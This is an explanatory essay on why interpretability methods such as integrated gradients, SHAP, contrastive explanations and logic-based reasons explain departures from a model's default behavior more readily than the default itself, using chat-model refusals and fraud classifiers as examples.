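# Why a Model's Default Behavior Is Harder to Explain Than Departures From It

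## Defaults, deviations and what a "why" question asks

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. In many of its methods, researchers run a model on two sets of inputs, or two versions of a model on the same input, and report what differs. This works well for explaining departures from a model's usual behavior. It is less obvious whether it can also explain the usual behavior, because the results leave out whatever the two sides have in common.

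Chat models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests by default and refuse a few. They will give a user a bread recipe, for example, but decline to explain how to culture anthrax. Researchers know a good deal about what triggers a refusal. They can identify the words in the request that matter, and in several models they have found a single internal direction whose removal largely stops the refusals. They have no comparably short explanation of what produces the recipe.

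A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, so it has learned to continue a very large body of text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as an exam paper would. A chat model is the same network after further training as an assistant. Activations are the internal vectors of numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. Steering means adding a vector to those activations, or removing one, to change what the model does. A model's default behavior is what it does when nothing in the input triggers something else. A deviation is behavior that differs from the default, usually because of something identifiable in the input or the activations. A method's reference is whatever it compares against, such as another prompt, an average over many prompts, or another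 model.

### Three senses of "default"

People use the word "default" loosely. It can mean the output a model produces most often, the fallback behavior when no trigger is present, or the character a developer has trained into the model, including its tone, formatting habits and readiness to help. The three usually coincide, but a small change in circumstances can make them differ.

Suppose pranksters find a chat model on a company's public website. In one day the model receives 1,000 messages, refuses the 600 that ask for something forbidden, and answers the other 400. Refusal is now its most frequent output, but answering is still the fallback, since the model would have answered any of the 600 messages if the sender had left the forbidden part out. Suppose the company has also given the model a standing instruction to talk like a pirate. The patient, slightly formal voice that the developer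 trained into the model then appears in none of the 1,000 replies, though it would return as soon as someone deleted the instruction. A researcher who averaged over the day's replies would get a baseline made mostly of refusals. One who edited the forbidden parts out of the messages would get answers instead, but they would be in pirate speech, so neither method would recover the trained-in voice.

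The word "normal" is similarly loose, and Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that this is no accident. They distinguish statistical norms (what usually happens) from prescriptive norms (what ought to happen), which include norms of proper functioning for machines and organs. They propose that people nonetheless rate events on a single scale from normal to abnormal that combines all of these. If they are right, anyone who thinks about a model's "normal" behavior is likely to switch between what it does most, what it does when undisturbed and what its makers intended, without noticing.

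### Trigger, mechanism and origin

"Why did the model do that?" can also be a request for different kinds of information. One is the trigger, a feature of the input without which the behavior would not have occurred. Another is the mechanism, the internal computation that leads from input to output. A third is the origin in training, the data or rewards that gave the model this tendency. For the anthrax refusal, all three are at least partly available. The trigger is the request for a pathogen, the mechanism involves the internal direction, and the tendency comes from the examples of refusal that developers include when they turn a base model into a chat model.

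The bread recipe is an example of the fallback, which has no trigger by definition, so the missing trigger is not a discovery about neural networks. The word "bread" explains why the recipe is for bread, but the fact that the model helps at all, in that voice and at that length, has no trigger. We can still ask about the default's mechanism and origin, but the usual way of answering those questions starts from a pair of cases that differ, and it is not clear which pair to use.

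### Fact and foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks are where the money is. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the story to show how much of a why-question goes unspoken. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is called the fact and Q the foil. The psychologist Denis Hilton held in 1990 that every why-question has an implicit "rather than". In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) base a nurse-scheduling program on this claim. The program explains its choices by working out what would have gone wrong otherwise.

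Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners fill in a foil that nobody has stated, using fifteen short vignettes and about 200 people in the United States. In one vignette, Sally opens a window, and the question "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean why Sally instead of Frank, why open it instead of leaving it shut, or why the window instead of the air conditioning. One group of participants chose what the questioner had meant. Three other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to what did happen, and what could have happened instead. The foils people chose correlated most strongly with what others thought could have happened instead (r = .82, against .62 for closeness and .58 for prior expectation). The foil therefore depends on which alternatives seem possible to the listener once the outcome is known. When a chat model gives a bread recipe, most people have no such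 alternative in mind, which may be part of why so few ask about it.

Peter Lipton gave the most influential philosophical account of such questions. A cause that explains a fact against one foil may fail to explain it against another. Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with two causes of a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the government's failure to stock food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

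This rules out what Lipton calls the exclusion model, in which we explain the fact alone and then note that it prevented the foil. If contrastive explanation worked that way, an explanation that worked against one incompatible foil would work against all of them. The model also cannot handle foils that are compatible with the fact. Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's illness did not protect Jones, yet it makes sense to ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. David Lewis had offered a better theory, that an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. In Lewis's example, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would still pass Lewis's test if Oxford had also invited him, even though it would then explain nothing about the choice.

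Lipton instead looks for a difference between the two histories. He draws on Mill's method of difference, the logic of the controlled experiment, in which one infers a cause from two cases that differ in only one respect. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, Miller (2017) sets out the resulting condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite something that caused P and that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but if both had it, the explanation must be some other difference between them.

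The condition is lopsided when applied to the chat model. If refusal is the fact and answering is the foil, the condition is met, because the request for a pathogen caused the refusal and nothing like it occurs in the bread conversation. If we instead ask why the model gave the recipe rather than refusing, the condition requires a cause of answering that has no counterpart in the anthrax conversation. There is no such cause if the two conversations differ only in that one contains a trigger. We can then say only that nothing set off a refusal, which is enough for some purposes but doesn't explain how the recipe came about. This argument assumes that the trigger is the only difference. Some internal process might run during ordinary answers and shut down during refusals, in which case the second question would have a proper answer. Only experiments on particular models can settle that.

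The same asymmetry follows from what Lipton considers the main advantage of contrastive questions. Asking what would have been different if Smith had not fallen ill is too vague to answer, because there are so many ways of not falling ill. Naming Jones as the foil removes much of the vagueness, because we then hold fixed every part of Smith's past that resembles Jones's, even if we don't know what the resemblances are. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap", because the difference between Smith and Jones is enough to produce the effect when added to a shared background that nobody has to describe.

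Lipton's example of a car that belches black smoke shows why a contrastive explanation is useful. He imagines that God gives the owner a complete deduction of the smoke from laws and prior conditions. This is little help, because many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running, and removing one of them may just stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally identifies the part that needs repair, but a mechanic could give that explanation correctly for years without learning how the engine turns fuel into motion. Similarly, comparing refused with answered prompts can show a developer what to adjust when a model refuses too often, but it doesn't explain anything that refusals and answers share, such as the grasp of English or the habit of replying as an assistant, because the comparison holds those things fixed.

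### Why people pick the abnormal condition

Lipton's condition specifies which causes can explain a contrast, but not why people choose the contrasts they do. Germund Hesslow, whom Miller credits with the first crisp definition of contrastive explanation, held that the best explanation brings out the most differences between the thing being explained and the objects of reference. On that view, the best explanation depends on the choice of reference, and people tend to choose the normal case.

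Hitchcock and Knobe report experiments that show how strong this tendency is. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are not. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. The shortage depended equally on both acts. Participants rated how much they agreed that each person caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

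The participants might have been assigning blame, so Hitchcock and Knobe tested stories with nobody to blame, in a study with 3,422 participants, 327 of them professional philosophers or holders of a doctorate in philosophy. In one story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not, but both do. Average agreement that the wire caused the short circuit was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. The philosophers also rated the red wire higher, at 5.3 versus 3.5.

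Their explanation is that after something abnormal happens, people readily consider how things would have gone if something normal had happened instead, but they rarely do the reverse. In an older experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a man who died in a traffic accident on the way home. Those who read that he had left work early wished he had left at his regular time, and those who read that he had taken a scenic route wished he had taken his usual one. A normal event can therefore be just as necessary to the outcome as an abnormal one and still be overlooked, because people rarely imagine an alternative to it.

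Hitchcock and Knobe defend the habit by arguing that putting the red wire back where it belongs is a better repair than moving the black one, which might have a different capacity or matter to some other part of the machine. That also seems right for debugging a model. But the habit is a poor guide when the question is whether the model's normal behavior is what its developers think it is, because the normal condition is then in doubt.

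Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* describes two findings that complicate the claim that people prefer abnormal causes. First, people prefer the abnormal cause when the outcome needs both causes, but tend to favor the normal one when either would have sufficed, so they have no general bias against normal causes. Second, in a finding Woodward takes from Cheng and Novick, people do not judge a factor that is always present to be even a minor cause. Oxygen, for example, is present almost everywhere on Earth, and people do not consider it a cause of a fire. A chat model's training as an assistant is likewise present in every conversation with it.

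Committing to one contrast can also limit what people discover. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, tested this on 340 adults. To explain why Alex ate the cake, someone can look for what distinguishes Alex from other people or what distinguishes cake from other food. Participants worked with noisy data in which regularities along several dimensions helped to predict the outcome, so the best predictions required finding more than one. Those who committed to one contrast, whether between agents or between the things acted on, were worse at discovering patterns outside it.

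That study applies to interpretability research only by analogy, because its participants were members of the public doing a short task, whereas a research group can rerun its analysis with a different reference. Contrasts can also help learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) found a benefit when an AI system's explanations contrasted its advice with the mistake a person was likely to make. The two results are compatible, since a contrast helps people learn the difference it singles out but can keep them from learning patterns that vary in other ways. Most of a model's default behavior lies outside the difference between refused and answered prompts, so a researcher who has spent months on that contrast may miss it.

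### Does a default need a cause?

One might object that nobody should expect an explanation of a default. Lipton noticed that his own account had trouble with cases like a particle that swerves when it passes through a field instead of moving in a straight line. The field made the difference, but there is no second particle to serve as the comparison. The foil is what would have happened without interference. Perhaps a chat model's default is like the straight line, and it is a confusion to ask for its cause.

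*Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, supplies the basis for this view. In Newton's physics, a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, and Maudlin remarks that it sounds odd to ask what causes it to stay there. If anything does, it is a "second-class" cause. The first-class causes are forces, which cause deviations from this inertial behavior. Maudlin calls laws quasi-Newtonian when some describe what a thing does when left alone and others describe what makes it do otherwise. He argues that people like to think this way about nearly everything because it makes causes easy to identify and allows rough predictions from little data. One of his examples is a computer program, which continues in its inertial state until someone touches the keyboard or mouse.

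This is a fair description of how people think about chat models, and it justifies some of their lack of curiosity. It also means that explaining a deviation depends on a prior claim about the default. Maudlin points out that without the law of inertia, nobody could tell that a particle's sudden movement needed a cause, since its natural motion might be jerky. Similarly, a researcher who treats refusal as the thing to explain has already assumed that the model answers unless something interferes.

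In most systems, the inertial state itself takes a lot of work to produce. Maudlin's example is the human body. Nobody looks for a cause of life the way coroners look for a cause of death, yet a body stays alive only through constant internal activity, and Maudlin says people should by rights demand several "causes of life" for each day they survive. A chat model's helpfulness is more like the body's survival than the inertia of Newton's particle. The particle's inertial state is a law of nature, and explanation can reasonably stop there. A chat model falls back on helpfulness because a developer trained it to, and the base model it came from may respond quite differently to the same words. Why this behavior is the fallback, and what computation sustains it from one word to the next, are therefore ordinary empirical questions, even if "what triggered it?" is not.

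Some systems have no inertial state. Maudlin describes the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is full or empty depending on its own state and the states of its eight neighbors the moment before. A full square has no natural tendency to stay full or to become empty. The cause of its state is the whole three-by-three pattern that preceded it, and the cause of that pattern is the five-by-five pattern one step earlier. In its arithmetic, a neural network looks more like the Game of Life than like Newton's particle. It computes each activation from earlier ones by the same operations whether the request concerns bread or anthrax, and no step is equivalent to a particle moving with no force acting on it. "The model answers unless something triggers a refusal" is a higher-level description, which may fit one of a model's behaviors closely and another hardly at all.

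## Feature attribution and the starting value it leaves unexplained

Feature attribution methods explain a single output by giving a score to each part of the input, such as the pixels of a photo, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. In the most popular methods, the scores add up to the difference between the output and a starting value, so they explain the output only in comparison with that value.

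### Dividing up a difference

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The user of this method has to supply a second input that contains no signal, such as a black image, as a reference. Most papers call this input the baseline.

The method moves in small steps along a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual input x. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output F changes as each feature changes. A feature's score is the distance it traveled multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

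score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores have a property called completeness, meaning they sum to F(x) − F(x′). They do not attribute the starting value, F(x′), to any feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the need for a reference with a tiny network, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method based only on that gradient would give the input no credit. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 gives it a score of 1. With a reference of 1.5, the score is 0 because the output is 1 at both the reference and the input. Both scores are correct, since each measures the change in output from a different reference.

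Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose output is close to zero, so that we can read the scores as dividing up the output itself. This works for detecting an elephant in a photo, because a black image scores about zero for "elephant". It is harder to apply to a chat model's default behavior, because the model would reply even to an empty message, and that reply would be part of the behavior we want to explain.

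SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from an average instead. Its base value is the output we would expect if we knew none of the features. SHAP then reveals the features one at a time and records how the expected output changes. The order can matter, so it averages over all possible orders. The result is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The full decomposition is

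f(x) = average output + sum of the feature contributions.

Suppose a model's average estimate for a house is $300,000 and its estimate for one house is $360,000. SHAP divides the $60,000 difference among the number of bedrooms, the location and so on, and takes the $300,000 as given. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A house that is average in every respect therefore gets a contribution of zero for every feature, and SHAP doesn't explain why the model values it at $300,000.

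Integrated gradients and SHAP are closely related. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) defines a family of attributions that sum to the difference between an output and a reference output, which can be an average or the output for one chosen input. If we run integrated gradients from many references and average the scores, they sum to F(x) minus the average output over those references, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) sets out. The starting value is then an average, as in SHAP, and the scores still do not explain it.

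### A fraud score that starts at 2%

The starting value can decide the outcome by itself. This is easiest to see with the weight of evidence, an older statistical quantity that Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) adapted for explaining classifiers in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. The weight of some evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the alternative is true. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

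log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence.

Suppose that 2% of a bank's card transactions are fraudulent. Before a classifier uses any details of a transaction, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98, and the natural logarithm of those odds is −3.89. A customer then makes a large purchase from an unfamiliar shop, which adds 1.5, and has it delivered to their usual address, which subtracts 0.4. The total is −2.79, which corresponds to about a 5.8% probability of fraud.

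The evidence has tripled the odds of fraud, from 1 to 49 to about 3 to 49. Yet if the bank blocks only transactions that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, it will let this one through because the prior odds were so low. A chart of the two features would show a long bar pointing toward fraud and a short one pointing away from it, so someone who saw only the chart might guess the wrong verdict. For the bank to block the transaction, the evidence would have to be more than 49 times as probable in a fraudulent transaction as in an honest one. For a purchase with nothing unusual about it, the weight of evidence might be zero, and then the features would explain nothing about why the bank let it through.

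The verdict also depends on the threshold. If the bank blocked everything above 5%, it would block this purchase on exactly the same numbers.

In an example from Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, a doctor can't learn the base rate of the flu from the weight of evidence a fever provides. They consider it an advantage that the formula separates the two, because people tend to neglect base rates and many interpretability tools don't display them. Their tool shows the prior odds next to the evidence.

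Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the tool on ten machine learning practitioners with between 1 and 20 years of experience. Each participant worked through a tutorial of about 40 minutes and then answered questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten struggled with prior class probabilities. On average, participants spent a third of the tutorial on that topic, and most ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They still correctly answered questions in the main study for which the priors were relevant. The researchers suggest that participants may have picked up the information indirectly, from the class probabilities on the screen. With ten people and one tool, the study can't show how common the difficulty is, but it suggests that displaying a starting value is not enough to make people understand it.

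### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference can change the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues about integrated gradients. For the same model and input, switching the reference from all zeros to the average input can reverse the signs of most features' scores, which indicate whether each feature raised or lowered the output.

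SHAP has the same problem, although its inventors proved that it is the only method in its class with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the Shapley value can be turned into an attribution method in many ways, which differ in how they use the model and the training data. The results differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness proof meaningless. Some versions give credit to features that the model never uses. More computing power does not make the versions converge. SHAP fills in missing features from a set of background examples, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats that set as part of the definition of what SHAP estimates, so the correct answer depends on the background chosen.

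A common experimental test does not settle the matter, because it needs a reference too. Researchers erase the pixels with the highest scores and measure how quickly the model's output falls, but they have to replace those pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of replacement affects the ranking of methods even for linear models. Integrated gradients is among the methods with the best possible score when the replacement is black, but a different set of methods is best when it is random noise.

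Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is correct behavior, as long as researchers state which reference they used and don't present the result as the only possible one. That seems right, since the answer to a contrastive question should depend on its foil. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast a simple chaotic system with known equations, so they could calculate correct explanations from the equations alone. The correct explanation for methods with a built-in reference differed from the one for methods with a user-chosen reference.

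Researchers choose references that bring out the deviation they care about. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) studies models that look for tumors in scanned tissue slides. It proposes using healthy tissue as the reference for a slide with a tumor, because the average of the whole dataset tends to favor whichever class is more common. This makes the scores better at picking out what distinguishes the tumor, but it also subtracts whatever the tumor slide and the healthy slides have in common.

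How an explanation represents a missing feature affects the people who use it, though not always helpfully. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they do this. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with the help of a model's score. None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate than having no explanation. Three, including one that used the average input as its reference, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. Reviewers tended to find one version confusing. It drew its reference from cases in which the model had given a particular output, which brings it close to an explicit contrast. So a well-chosen contrast may correctly answer a precise question without helping someone decide whether to block a payment.

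### Two labels at a time

The reference can be another label instead of another input. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) keep the input fixed and compare two labels the model could have given it. One of their models reads short biographies and predicts the person's occupation, so a user can ask why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

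The network turns the biography into a vector h. Its last layer has one weight vector for each occupation, and an occupation's score is the dot product of its weight vector with h. Jacovi and colleagues subtract the surgeon's weights from the dentist's to get a direction u, and then project h onto u. This keeps the part of h that separates the two labels and discards the rest.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose h is (2, 1), the dentist's weights are (3, 1) and the surgeon's weights are (3, −1). The scores are 7 for dentist and 5 for surgeon. The direction u is (0, 2), so projection changes h to (0, 1) and the scores to 1 and −1. Dentist still leads by 2 points, but both labels have lost the 6 points they got from the first number in h. That number might represent medical vocabulary, which would be a large part of why both occupations scored highly.

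Jacovi and colleagues deliberately discard whatever the fact and the foil share, because a contrastive explanation can leave it out. Their method can reveal what a single list of important features would hide. In one experiment, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers already knew that such models tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words. Jacovi and colleagues found that the shared words strongly affected the choice between "follows" and "neither" (an effect of 0.433 on a scale from −1 to 1) but barely affected the choice between "follows" and "contradicts" (0.006).

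Some of what a contrast cancels should be canceled. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, consider adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class in a linear classifier. Every class score shifts equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the feature's attribution for any single class changes. Attributions that compare a class with the others do not change, as they should not, because the model's behavior is the same.

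However, this defense covers only what *all* the labels share. Suppose that in the example above, "accountant" has weights (1, 0) and so a score of 2. "Dentist" scores 5 points higher, and 4 of those points come from the first number, which the projection erased. With only two possible labels, nothing can be lost this way. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so any two of them may have a lot in common that they don't share with the rest.

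Yin and Neubig (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Given the text "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution methods tend to give the most credit to the last word, "from", which makes a verb ending in "-ing" likely. Yin and Neubig instead calculate how each input word affects the score of "barking" minus the score of an alternative word, called the foil. The word "dog" makes the difference when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking".

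They tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". We know "teenagers" should matter here because it makes the plural correct. For both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally matched the known evidence better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction.

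Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary attribution, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gains were small, but the contrastive version's improvement over the ordinary one was statistically significant, and a second attribution method showed a similar improvement.

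In the dog example, the contrast leaves out the grammar. "Barking", "crying" and "walking" all end in "-ing", so the role of "from" largely cancels out. A researcher could recover it by choosing "bark" as the foil, but only after thinking to ask about verb endings. The bread recipe is harder because its helpful tone and length are spread over hundreds of tokens, and it isn't obvious which foil would reveal them.

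### Giving credit to the constants

Another approach also gives credit to bias terms, the constants that neurons in most networks add whatever the input is. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that, for a common type of network, the output exactly equals the input multiplied by its gradients plus the bias terms multiplied by theirs. Because this sum accounts for the entire output, the method needs no reference.

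The full-gradient paper applies its method to the same tiny network that Sundararajan and colleagues used, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), at x = 2. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 attributed the entire output of 1 to the input. The full-gradient method attributes none of it to the input and all of it to the first constant in the formula. This is also reasonable, since small changes to the input at x = 2 don't affect the output.

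Srinivas and Fleuret argue that biases are too important to leave out. Even a linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters, counting its bias, so D scores cannot summarize it, and a deep network has a bias at every neuron. They report that image maps that include the biases did better than other methods in pixel-erasing tests. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) also examined the role of biases, in more than 20 image classifiers, but proposes giving credit to activity inside the network instead.

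If we write the fraud classifier's log odds as a constant plus the evidence, the full-gradient method assigns −3.89 to the constant. This correctly shows the bank where the default is located in the model. But it doesn't explain why the model leans toward "not fraud", beyond showing that the constant is negative.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, instead remove every bias term. The output for an all-zero input is then zero, so integrated gradients from that reference attributes the whole output to the features. They found that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Removing the biases does not eliminate defaults, though. Developers often rescale features so that the average is zero, and a fraud classifier without biases would then have to give a perfectly average transaction log odds of zero, or a 50% chance of fraud. To give it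 a lower probability, the classifier would have to rely on some feature that is present in every transaction. The attribution would then credit that feature with the base rate, as though it were evidence about the particular purchase.

### Explaining a base rate by the training data

The training data does explain the 2%, however, because about 2% of its transactions were fraudulent. Attribution methods miss this explanation because they analyze only the input. Alvarez-Melis et al. and Jacovi et al. both allow that an explanation may cite training data, although their own methods score parts of the input.

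For some models the reply is provably right. If a developer fits a logistic regression in the standard way, with a constant term and no penalty on the weights, its average predicted probability on the training data equals the share of positive cases there. The explanation is also contrastive, because we can explain why the base rate is 2% rather than 50% by pointing to a different training set, such as one from which the developer had removed most of the honest transactions to balance the classes. The starting value is therefore unexplained only when we compare inputs, and we can explain it by comparing models.

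The base rate in the training data explains where the default came from, but not how the model produces it. Two classifiers trained on the same transactions might both start at 2%, one because of a bias term and the other because of a feature that never varies. They would then behave differently if that feature began to vary, for example because the bank started accepting a second currency. The explanation from training data is also short mainly because a base rate is a single number that a developer can check by counting. It is also true that a chat model was trained on helpful answers, but nobody can work out how it will reply to a request for a bread recipe by counting training examples.

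## When "nothing triggered" needs a longer reason than a trigger

Most attribution methods need a reference because they divide up the difference between two outputs. Logic-based methods instead identify input features that are enough to guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. Such an explanation can account for a default without a reference, but if the default means that none of many triggers is present, the explanation has to cover every trigger.

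### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Suppose a classifier f gives an input v the output c. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for c if every input with the same values as v on S also gets c:

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = c.

A set C of features is a contrastive reason if we can change the output by changing only features in C:

for some x: xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside C, and f(x) ≠ c.

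Both sets must also be minimal, meaning that the condition fails if we remove any feature. One input can have several sufficient reasons, some longer than others. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) calls these sets "abductive" and "contrastive" explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes them as answers to "Why?" and "Why not?" questions.

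*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with three binary features. The classifier outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The input (1, 0, 0) gets 0. Its only sufficient reason is {x₂, x₃}, because the output is 0 whenever both are 0. It has two contrastive reasons, {x₂} and {x₃}, because changing either one to 1 changes the output. None of these reasons includes x₁.

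The example follows a general rule that Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Every sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive reasons, and every contrastive reason is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons. The proof relies on a 1980s theorem about diagnosing faults, but we can also show directly why the rule holds. If a sufficient reason S had no feature in common with some contrastive reason C, we could change the output by changing C while S stayed fixed, so S would not guarantee the output. Conversely, suppose a set shares a feature with every contrastive reason but doesn't guarantee the output. Then some input agrees with v on that set and gets a different output. The features on which the two inputs differ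 must contain a contrastive reason, and the set shares no feature with it, which contradicts the assumption.

### A filter with five triggers

Suppose a company's filter blocks any outgoing message that contains a card number, a password, a home address, a threat or a slur, and allows everything else. If a message contains a password and none of the others, the password alone guarantees that the filter blocks it, so the sufficient reason has one member. If a message contains none of the five, the sufficient reason for allowing it has five members, the absence of each trigger, because the absence of any four doesn't rule out the fifth.

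| Triggers in the message | Output | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allow | One, of size 5 | Five, of size 1 |
| One | Block | One, of size 1 | One, of size 1 |
| Two | Block | Two, of size 1 | One, of size 2 |
| Five | Block | Five, of size 1 | One, of size 5 |

Each contrastive reason for an allowed message describes one change that would have made the filter depart from its default and block the message. "The filter would have blocked this if it had contained a password" is true, and it helps someone who wants to know what to leave out of the next message. But it doesn't explain why the filter allowed this one, since a message without a password may still contain a threat. A full explanation requires all five contrastive reasons together.

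This counts against the strongest version of the claim that contrastive methods can't explain defaults. A researcher who found every contrastive reason for an allowed message could use them to work out the sufficient reason, without any other kind of experiment. But they would need all the reasons. Someone who has discovered only four of the five triggers can't fully explain any allowed message, although they can fully explain every block those four cause.

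The asymmetry reappears if we ask for changes that guarantee a new output. A contrastive reason only has to make a different output possible. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a stricter explanation, which lists the features to change, their new values, and the other features to hold fixed to guarantee the new output. Adding a password to an allowed message guarantees a block, whatever else the message contains. To guarantee that the filter allows a message blocked for its password, we must delete the password and also keep the other four triggers out.

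Common attribution methods may be more closely related to contrastive reasons. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues found in experiments that contrastive reasons correlate strongly with the explanations SHAP produces.

### Lists that end in "else"

Some classifiers have an explicit default. A decision list is a series of if-then rules that a computer tries in order until one applies, and its last rule is usually an "else" with no conditions. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, give this example, in which A, B and C are features and H is the class to predict:

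- if A, then H
- else if B, then not H
- else if C, then H
- else not H.

Yu and colleagues measure the size of a prediction's explanation by counting the conditions in the rule that fired and in every rule before it, then adding one for the class. They count the earlier rules because a full explanation has to include why none of those fired. A prediction from the first rule of the example has size 2, one from the second has size 3, and one from the third has size 4. A prediction from the "else" also has size 4, because all three earlier rules had to fail but the "else" adds no condition of its own. So the default is no harder to explain than the rule just above it, and both explanations are long because of their position in the list.

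The alternative is a decision set, whose rules have no order. If one rule fires, that rule is the whole explanation. If none fires, Yu and colleagues count the entire set as the explanation, because explaining why the model made no prediction requires every rule.

Researchers built lists and sets of rules for 71 public datasets. Among models that had to fit the training data perfectly, the smallest lists needed an average of 7.0 conditions and classes to explain a prediction, while the smallest sets needed 3.3. When some errors were allowed in exchange for smaller models, lists needed an average of 2.1 and sets needed 3.4. These smaller lists contained only about 2.4 conditions and classes in total, so explaining a default meant showing that only a few earlier rules had failed.

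Counting every failed rule can also overstate how long an explanation needs to be. Suppose a mail program has three rules, with the same structure as an example from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva. If the sender is a known contact and the message is a reply, the program delivers it. Otherwise, if the message contains a link, the program quarantines it. Otherwise, the program delivers it. A message from a stranger with no link reaches the last rule, and its explanation has a size of 4 under the measure. But "no link" is a sufficient reason on its own, because the program delivers any message without a link, under either the first rule or the last. A default output can therefore have a sufficient reason of length one, even when two rules must fail before the program reaches it.

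It can be hard even to find out whether a decision list will ever reach its default. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that deciding whether a decision list assigns a given class to any input at all is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is easy, but a method that quickly found an answer in every case would also provide fast solutions to a huge family of problems with no known fast method.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a decision list. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)". For each bracket, write a rule that outputs "no" if the bracket is false, and add a default that outputs "yes":

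- if not a and not b, then no
- else if a and not c, then no
- else yes.

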